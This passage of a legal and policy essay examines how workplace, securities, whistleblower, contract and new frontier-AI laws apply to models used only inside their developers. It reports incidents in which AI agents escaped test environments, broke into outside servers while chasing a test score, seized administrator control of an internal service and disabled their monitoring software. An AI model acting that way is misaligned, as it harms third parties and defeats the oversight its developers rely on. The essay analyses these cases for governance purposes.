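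The general duty clause can cover hazards as hard to predict as an animal's behavior. In 2010 a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida, and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's citation. SeaWorld knew the whale's history and could have kept trainers farther away. A developer would be in a similar position if its own records showed that a model behaved dangerously and the model could physically hurt the developer's staff.

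Few models can physically injure an employee. A model might do so if it controlled a robot, or if staff followed its instructions while handling a dangerous chemical. Carrying out a laboratory protocol for a virus could also endanger staff, although writing one, as people did in one of Anthropic's trials, does not. OSHA could then require better ventilation and protective equipment, but these measures would not address the model itself. An agent that attacks a stranger's computers puts the engineer who started it in no physical danger.

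A lawyer might argue that a model that could help start an epidemic endangers the developer's staff along with everyone else. The Supreme Court made this argument much harder in 2022, when it blocked an OSHA rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested for COVID-19. The majority held that OSHA can regulate the dangers of a job, but not dangers that people face in daily life. It accepted that OSHA could protect researchers who work with the virus. OSHA could answer that an AI disaster, unlike COVID-19, would come from the employer's own work. Even so, a court would probably see the case as an attempt to use workplace safety law to regulate public safety.

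OSHA can order an employer to remove a hazard and can impose fines, with a 2025 maximum of about $165,000 for a wilful violation. In an emergency, the Labor Department can ask a federal court to stop a workplace practice that could soon cause death or serious harm. That provision doesn't specify whose death, so it is the closest workplace law comes to a power to halt a dangerous training run. But it is part of a statute about workers, and after the vaccine case a judge would be unlikely to extend it to the public.

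OSHA inspectors can enter a workplace, with a warrant if the employer refuses, and interview employees in private. Employees can request an inspection. Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, but they have no duty to tell the agency that a model has escaped from its test environment.

### What a developer must tell its investors

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2018 the SEC sued Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares, for misleading investors about its technology. *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (Stephan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which is also private, has been seeking up to $20 billion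 from investors. The rule prohibits OpenAI from deceiving those investors about its models, whether or not it has released them.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion finds a defect in an internal model, and there is a 2 percent chance that the defect will force a shutdown that halves the company's value. The expected loss is $10 billion, and investors would want to know. If the defect instead had a 2 percent chance of doing $100 billion of damage to strangers, and courts would make the developer pay only $5 billion of it, the company's expected loss would be $100 million, or 0.01 percent of its value. Courts don't apply such arithmetic mechanically, but securities law is concerned with losses to investors,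 who may lose little when the public is harmed.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate Rule 10b-5(b) merely by saying nothing about a subject. A developer that never mentions its tests to investors may therefore be safe, but one that tells them its tests are secure must not hide a serious escape. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August an internal model it has no plans to ship. Rule 10b-5 alone would not obviously have required that disclosure, although an investor might care how much a company spends on a model that will earn nothing directly.

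A case about Google is the closest precedent for an incident that a company discovers internally. In 2018 its staff found that a flaw in the social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for years. The parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue, reasoning that warning of a possible event can be misleading if it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer would risk a similar suit if it warned investors that its agents could escape when they already had.

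### What a public offering adds

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, and describe the main risks to its business. If the document contains a material error or omission, investors can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* explains that a company that files confidentially can prepare an offering without releasing its risk disclosures. It must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

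Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft S-1 on 1 June. It published the filing on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also said that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had published an account of some of these incidents in July, although NDTV calls them previously undisclosed.

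Anthropic also warned investors about internal deployment. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models" (filing quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Anthropic also relies on indicators that may lag behind events (Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*), so it could notice a major acceleration only afterwards, and disclosure law can't make it report the acceleration before then.

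Commentators disagree about how much weight these warnings deserve. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk used to have few consequences for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for its statements in a prospectus. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the dangers to sound normal. Liability also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, because it is hard to sue over a danger the company disclosed. The delay and the break-ins are more informative than the general warnings because they are specific events, and someone could disprove a false account of them.

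A listed company must keep reporting after its offering. Under a 2023 SEC rule, it has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding the incident is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own information and to the systems it owns or uses. A material theft of an unreleased model's weights would clearly count, and agents taking over one of the company's servers might. An attack by those agents on a third party's computers probably would not count, though the company might have to disclose it for other reasons.

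Public promises about training now carry some legal risk for Anthropic as well. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If managers knew this was false, shareholders could try to sue, but courts often dismiss such general assurances as too vague for an investor to rely on. Shareholders who wanted more caution could not force it by voting, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)).

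OpenAI has not published a registration statement. When it filed confidentially in June, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was delaying the offering amid safety concerns (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). In November he said that a private company can make decisions more freely, especially about safety (askanews, *OpenAI, Altman*). Stephan reports that OpenAI has moved the listing to the first half of 2027, though on 4 December *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) still described it as only a possibility. Altman may be right that a private company can more easily accept a costly delay, but staying private also means that OpenAI does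 not have to publish the kind of information that Anthropic had to.

Other developers belong to listed companies. Google and Meta have been public for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. An AI incident is less likely to be material to a company that also earns a great deal from advertising or rockets.

The SEC can investigate any of these companies, demand documents and seek penalties for misleading investors. Its remedies concern what the company tells people. A developer that accurately disclosed a reckless training programme would satisfy securities law, and the SEC could not order it to stop the training.

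### Which disclosures by employees federal law protects

Employees may know about an unreleased model's failures long before investors do. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue that ordinary whistleblower law fails AI workers because it protects people who report violations of law, and many of the risks that worry these workers are not yet illegal.

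This is right about most federal laws an AI company employee might use, but the laws for government contractors are an important exception.

| Law | Whose staff it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Private employers generally | Dangers to workers | The employer or OSHA |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Listed companies and their contractors | Certain kinds of fraud and violations of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
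| Dodd-Frank Act | Any company | Possible securities violations | The SEC |
| Contractor whistleblower laws | Federal contractors and grant recipients | Misuse of the contract, related violations of law, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Congress, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement or a manager who investigates misconduct |

Suppose an engineer discovers that an unreleased model can help a novice make a nerve agent, and that her company has given it to all its staff without safeguards. The company may have broken no law and misled no investor, in which case the securities statutes would not protect her. If the company has a Defense Department contract, however, she could take the test results to the department's inspector general. The contractor laws protect her if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific. Test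 results for a particular model would support that belief much better than a general fear of superintelligence would. The wording of these laws does not require the danger to be related to the contract, though a court might.

This protection does not cover going to a journalist, and details of an unreleased model are usually trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer would therefore take a greater risk if she handed over files about a danger that broke no law.

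Anthropic's staff gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company registered its shares, but OpenAI's staff don't have it yet. Staff at either company can report possible securities violations to the SEC, and an SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would cover more of what AI employees worry about. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report either a company's failure to respond properly to a specific public safety danger or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Either problem can arise before a release, and the protections would apply even if the company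 had no government contract. Some states already protect certain reports about frontier models.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Grassley, a Republican, will lose control of the Judiciary Committee's agenda. The bill's supporters in both parties could still revive it.

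Whistleblower laws protect the person who makes the report. An agency that receives one gains evidence but no new power over the model.

### Conditions in contracts and funding

An agency that buys AI could make the contract depend on terms that no regulator can order, such as access to unreleased models, isolated test environments or notice before staff receive a new model. The Institute for Law & AI counts federal funding conditions among the more promising existing authorities. It also suggests attaching oversight conditions to contracts under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government subsidise industries or commit to buying their products.

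All of this works only if developers agree to it, and the leading ones have little need for the money. Four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth at most $200 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). That maximum is just over 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Developers may value government work for other reasons, such as prestige or influence, but they could easily refuse a demanding condition on a contract of that size.

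The government has also used its position as a customer to demand fewer limits on a model. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Whatever the outcome, the next administration could drop a safety condition from government contracts or replace it with a condition against safeguards.

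Defence contracts already require contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about cyber incidents that affect systems holding certain defence information. This duty does not cover a computer cluster that is used to train a model but holds no such information.

S. 5601, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would go much further. It would apply to companies seeking or holding at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, and recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report material security incidents, within 72 hours if there were an acute national security risk. These requirements would apply before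 a model's release, but Congress has not passed the bill.

An agency can enforce a contract's terms by withholding payment or ending the contract. A company that knowingly lies about complying in order to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Contract terms could therefore be a more reliable source of information than voluntary promises.

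Contract conditions are legally safest when they relate to what the agency is buying. In 2021 President Biden tried to require federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated, relying on a statute about economical and efficient purchasing, and several courts blocked the requirement. A presidential order requiring every contractor to follow rules for training frontier models could be challenged on the same grounds. A Pentagon contract requiring the developer to secure the model the Pentagon was paying for would be much easier to defend.

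### The four kinds of law compared

| Law | When it applies to an unreleased model | What the government can do | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty clause | The model exposes employees to death or serious physical harm | Order the employer to remove the hazard, and fine it | Inspections, complaints and injury reports |
| Securities law | The company misleads investors about a material fact | Seek penalties and an end to the deception | Company filings, subpoenas and tips |
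| Whistleblower law | An employee makes a protected report about it | Help the employee get her job back or receive compensation | The employee's report |
| Contract and funding conditions | The developer agrees to terms that cover it | Enforce those terms, or stop buying | Whatever reports and inspections the contract provides |

The laws that protect employees, investors and the government as customer don't let an agency stop a training run because it endangers the public. Suppose an engineer at a Pentagon contractor tells the inspector general that AI agents in a training run have been breaking into hospital computers, and that the company plans to resume the run the next morning. OSHA would find no worker in danger. The SEC could investigate whether the company had misled its investors, but that might take years to establish. The Pentagon could threaten to cancel its contract, but the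 company could decide that the run was worth more than the contract.

The engineer's evidence would still be valuable to the government. The FBI could warn the hospitals that night and open an investigation. If the managers knew about the break-ins and resumed anyway, prosecutors would have much better evidence of intent than they have about any of the 2026 incidents. The FTC would have the records of past failures it needs to show that another injury is likely.

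## Statutes and bills that define internal use

California and New York have passed laws that explicitly mention the internal use of AI models, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would do the same nationally. Unlike the older federal statutes, these texts were written with frontier models in mind. Some of the drafts still omit internal deployment almost entirely, usually because of a single definition.

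California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same wording on internal use and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper compared both with the EU AI Act and with the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They read the New York Act in January 2026, before the state finalised it that spring.

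Two more federal bills followed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of frontier developers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or stop an AI system.

| Law or bill | What counts as deployment | What it requires for a model that only the developer uses |
|---|---|---|
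| SB 53 (California) | Making the model available to a third party | A risk review before "extensive" internal use, and regular confidential summaries of internal risk |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Making the model available to a third party | Nearly the same as California, and the developer must register |
| EU AI Act | Putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for one's own use | Probably the Act's usual duties, unless the system exists only for scientific research |
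| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Giving access outside the developer's custody | Code, data and weights on request, but the bill's ban on noncompliant deployment never applies |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Making the model available to a third party | A risk review before internal use, quarterly summaries, and obedience to emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No definition, but the bill covers companies that offer the technology to third parties | Nothing |

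### What "extensively" means

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model. Giving a third party, such as an outside tester, access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report on Claude Mythos Preview while only the company's staff had access to it.

Separate duties on internal use apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

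Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. A model's use can be extensive by some of these measures but not others. When Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February, the use was extensive by almost any of them. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is harder to classify, because only a few OpenAI staff used it but they ran hundreds of copies at once.

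The word appears only in the clause about the review, so Kwon and Casper overstate the problem when they treat it as the threshold at which regulation of internal use begins. The duties to manage internal risk and to send officials a summary apply to internal use of any extent. A developer that called its use limited might skip the review before giving staff the model, but it would still have to send the state a summary afterwards.

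The developer also writes the framework, so it gets to define the word first. If it chose "access by more than half of all employees", hundreds of people could use a model for months without a review. California's attorney general could argue that this definition is unreasonable and can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the statute gives a court little basis for judging it. But a developer that adopted a strict definition would have to follow it.

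Kwon and Casper describe two ways a legislature could avoid the word. It could list facts about what the model does, such as whether the company depends on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Or it could set a numerical limit, such as the total computation used to run the model. Officials can check a number more easily, but a single agent with permission to change the company's training code might use too little computation to reach the limit. A statute could use both tests and apply when there is either a large amount of use or one dangerous permission.

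### "Own use" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the European Union, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use". The Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question but argues that the best reading covers most cases.

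The argument depends on two exemptions being narrow. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company markets a system or puts it into service. On Apollo's reading, this covers pretraining and post-training but stops applying once staff start to use the system for work. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Apollo borrows a definition of scientific research from European chemicals law, which limits it to controlled work on a laboratory scale that isn't aimed at developing a product. Under that definition, the exemption could cover a model that a company built to study how models deceive people, but not one that writes code for the company's next commercial product.

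This would make the European exemption much narrower than the American exemption for new chemicals, which expressly includes research for the development of a product. If Apollo is right, using a model for commercial AI research counts as ordinary use in Europe, and the developer can't avoid the Act by calling that work research.

General-purpose models are a harder case because the Act's rules for them refer to placing a model on the market and do not mention own use. Apollo relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers nearly always do this before staff can use a model, because the model needs tools and permissions.

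Under the same recital, these rules don't apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. That exception helps the other side, but it excludes general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Frontier models exceed that figure, so the recital as a whole favours Apollo Research's position, although a recital can only guide a court and does not bind it.

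Kwon and Casper mostly accept Apollo's conclusion, but they cite Apollo's analysis for it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also write that European regulators receive only a high-level framework for a purely internal model, because the detailed report is due when a company places the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

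Location also limits the Act's reach. A developer whose staff use a model only in San Francisco does not put it into service in the EU. Apollo suggests the Act might still apply if the developer gives the model's output to employees in the EU, but the developer could avoid this by keeping EU employees off the project.

### A model retrained every night

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the laws they compared: the scope is unclear, assessments stay fixed while the systems keep changing, and regulators need to know about a system before they can ask about it.

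Suppose a developer tests a new model on 1 January and gives it to ten engineers. Every night the developer trains the model further on the company's code and the previous day's work. More teams ask for access, but nobody at the company holds a meeting to decide whether to deploy the model. By the end of March, 400 people depend on it and it can start training runs by itself.

Under SB 53, the developer should have reviewed the risks before its use of the model became extensive, but it is not obvious when that happened. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the answer would be clear but unhelpful: the company never deployed the model, because the model never left its custody. If Apollo is right, the EU AI Act gives the most useful answer, since a system is in service from the first day that staff use it for its intended purpose. Even then, the developer might claim that the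 ten engineers were still testing the model in January and February.

The nightly changes are a bigger problem. Suppose that on 1 January the model succeeds at 20 percent of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and each night's training multiplies that rate by 1.01. After 90 nights, on 1 April, the rate is

20% × 1.01<sup>90</sup> ≈ 49%.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the developer's framework to explain when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but the developer chooses the criterion. For example, a developer might reassess after a 25 percent increase in a measure that rises 1 percent each night. If it compares each version with the one from the day before, it will never reassess. If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, it must reassess after 23 nights. A legislature could require the second comparison in one sentence, but none of the laws in the table clearly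 does.

Europe comes closest, through a voluntary code of practice for developers. A signatory must update its safety report when it has reason to believe that a change, such as giving the model new tools, has materially undermined its earlier reasoning. Updates therefore depend on events rather than fixed dates, but the developer still judges whether a change is material. Copies add to the difficulty because several teams can each train their own version of the model for their own purposes, after which the January assessment describes none of the versions in use.

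The developer would have to send the quarterly summary even if it thought nothing had changed. But SB 53 lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing, so the interval could be longer. A summary sent on 1 April might also be based on the January tests, when the model was less than half as good at hacking.

Finally, officials may not know that the model exists. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in commerce. The Energy Department could demand such a developer's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper object that the department would have to know whom to ask, and an internal system gives it no reason to ask anyone. This is less of a problem for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which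 are well known for training frontier models. But the department would still not know which of their internal models to ask about, or when the weights it had received were out of date.

New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, which helps officials find companies they have never heard of. Registration identifies the company but not its models, so officials would have to learn about this model from the confidential summaries. Neither state requires the test results that officials would need to check those summaries.

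### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It keeps California's definition of "deploy" and adds internal use separately in the provisions meant to cover it. A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides "whether to internally utilize" a model. The bill drops the word "extensively", so developers would not have to judge how much use is extensive, but this creates a smaller ambiguity about whether testing counts as internal use. If it does, a developer would have to decide whether to use a model before it had test results to review. The bill directs a new Commerce Department official to write minimum requirements for frameworks, which could settle whether testing counts.

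The FRONTIER Act deals with changing models more thoroughly than the state laws do because it requires outside assessment. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by Commerce, and the bill expressly extends the assessor's work to internal use. The assessor would report at least every six months, and would have to file a further report within seven days if new abilities or changes to the model made its earlier findings invalid. In the example, the assessor would decide whether the nightly changes mattered, and would have a right of access to the company's records, staff and systems. The 90 nights of internal training would not count as a "substantial modification" under the bill, because that term covers only a significant change in how a model "is deployed".

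Developers would also have to report a "critical safety incident" to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. It excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but it has no general exclusion for tests. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if this qualified, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

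Section 8 would let the government stop a training run because it endangers the public, a power that none of the older federal statutes clearly provides. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. A provisional order could take effect without notice in an emergency and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Wilful violation would be a crime.

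An emergency order would also apply to any model the developer made by modifying the restricted model's weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on its output. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the order by retraining the model. This may be the bill's most useful provision for internal deployment, because it covers the whole family of models without anyone having to identify each one.

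The standard for an order is high. The Hugging Face attack did not obviously threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage, so even if Commerce had received a report in July, it might not have had the power to stop the test. An engineer's evidence that agents were breaking into hospital computers would be a much stronger basis for an order.

If the bill became law, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose, which critics suspected it of doing in June. It could still act on other grounds, such as diversion to a foreign intelligence service, but courts would then have to decide whether those grounds were genuine.

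As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois measure as targets. The ban would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for reports on internal use. A developer might therefore not have to report on its internal models to anyone for some months. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) assessed the draft on which the FRONTIER Act was based, and judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

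### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a response, up to a complete shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Their announcement cited the attack, but they had not written the bill in response to it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face made the attack public.

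The timing helps explain why the bill applies so poorly to the attack. It covers a company only if the company makes the technology available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never made its research model available to third parties. Its other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale but too new to have earned anything in 2025, so it could meet the revenue requirement only if "technology" means the whole series of GPT models.

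The definition of a "covered incident" is a greater obstacle, because the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the agents' activity stopped being red-teaming once they escaped, because the AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment". But "other structured testing" has no such condition, and the agents were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test when they broke in. Broadband Breakfast, a technology policy news site, raises the same doubt about whether the bill would cover such an incident.

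The drafters probably wanted to protect safety research. A company that asks a model to resist a shutdown to see whether it will shouldn't have to report the result as an emergency. The drafters could have protected such tests by excluding only behaviour that the test was meant to produce and that stayed inside the test environment. The company would then still have to report an attack on someone else's servers, even if the attack began during a test.

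The bill would apply to some internal use. If a company's staff used a model that was also on sale, and the model disabled the software monitoring it, the company would have to report the incident even though no customer was involved. California alleges that OpenAI found internally deployed agents able to disable their monitoring software. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies every year, and could use those updates to widen the bill's coverage, possibly to research models. The bill gives the department no similar power over the definition of an incident, so only Congress could extend that definition to tests.

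A later bill, the American AI Security Act, ties its requirements even more directly to release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before its initial release, and the agency could extend that by another 30. The developer's staff could apparently use the model for any length of time before the review began.

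### Anthropic's draft and developers with no revenue

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has privately given to members of Congress. Under the bill, developers would test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. The government could block a model's "release or use" if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

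The word "use" suggests that the power would cover internal deployment, but that depends on the draft's definitions, which Anthropic has not published. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue the order first and defend it afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from an order like the one Anthropic received in June, so the company has an interest in that requirement. It would also delay a halt, although judges can act within hours in an emergency.

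One clear advantage of Anthropic's approach for internal deployment is that it could cover a developer that sells nothing. Most of these laws use revenue to exempt small companies. Safe Superintelligence has nothing to sell, so it falls below California's $500 million threshold however capable its models become. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only if it has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years. The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft would apply to a developer of very large models once either its yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research passed $1 billion.

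The FRONTIER Act would still partly cover such a developer. Its rules on incident reports and emergency orders would apply to any company that trains a large enough model, whatever its revenue. But this developer would not have to register, publish a framework or send quarterly summaries of internal risk, so Commerce would probably hear about its models only after something had gone wrong.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

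By 1 December neither chamber had passed any of these federal bills. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, said Congress could still pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican will still be president.

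Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary she released on 19 November, the new version would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, though she had not yet published the bill text. California's and New York's rules on internal use might then survive wherever they were stricter. Lau and colleagues add, citing Politico, that the new version would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors largely without people. Such a rule would apply because of the work a model does, so a developer could have to report to the government even if no customer had access to the model, provided that the bill defined recursive self-improvement more clearly than the state laws define "extensively".

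## Whether the law should apply before release

The argument for applying the law before release has four premises: that serious harm can happen while a model is still inside the company, that the threat of lawsuits and the developer's own interest do not prevent enough of it, that legislators can workably define what the law covers, and that the benefits of applying the law earlier outweigh the burdens. Rejecting any of these is a reason to leave the law unchanged. The premises need much more support if developers would have to wait for permission than if they would only have to report.

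The main alternative is to regulate only what people do with AI. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writes that "policy should focus on how AI is used, not how AI is built". He points out that the law punishes a killer whatever the weapon, but doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Lawmakers also left the technical protocols behind email and the web alone, and held people responsible for using them to break the law. Perault heads AI policy at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in light rules on development.

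### Serious harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face and the other break-ins of 2026 show that tests can harm outsiders, but not that they can cause a catastrophe. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A sceptic could add that a released model reaches millions of strangers, while an internal one reaches a few thousand employees whom the company can supervise.

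Supporters of applying the law before release reply that the same failure would do more damage with a more capable model. The agents that entered Hugging Face were mainly looking for how OpenAI scored their test, and the harm might have been much greater if they had had a different goal. This is an extrapolation, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the worse case is.

Supporters worry about some harms that would not look like accidents. Stix and colleagues describe a company that automates its own AI research and, unnoticed by outsiders, gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the more ordinary example of a developer that uses a powerful internal model to make money on the financial markets. Both cases are hypothetical, but either could happen without a release.

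Perault's comparison with hammers assumes that a tool does nothing until a customer uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with no customer involved. His principle could still cover the attack, because OpenAI was using the models when they did the damage. A law about use can therefore apply before release. Perault mainly opposes duties that apply before anyone has done harm, and that position depends on how well the threat of punishment deters harm.

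### Whether liability prevents enough of it

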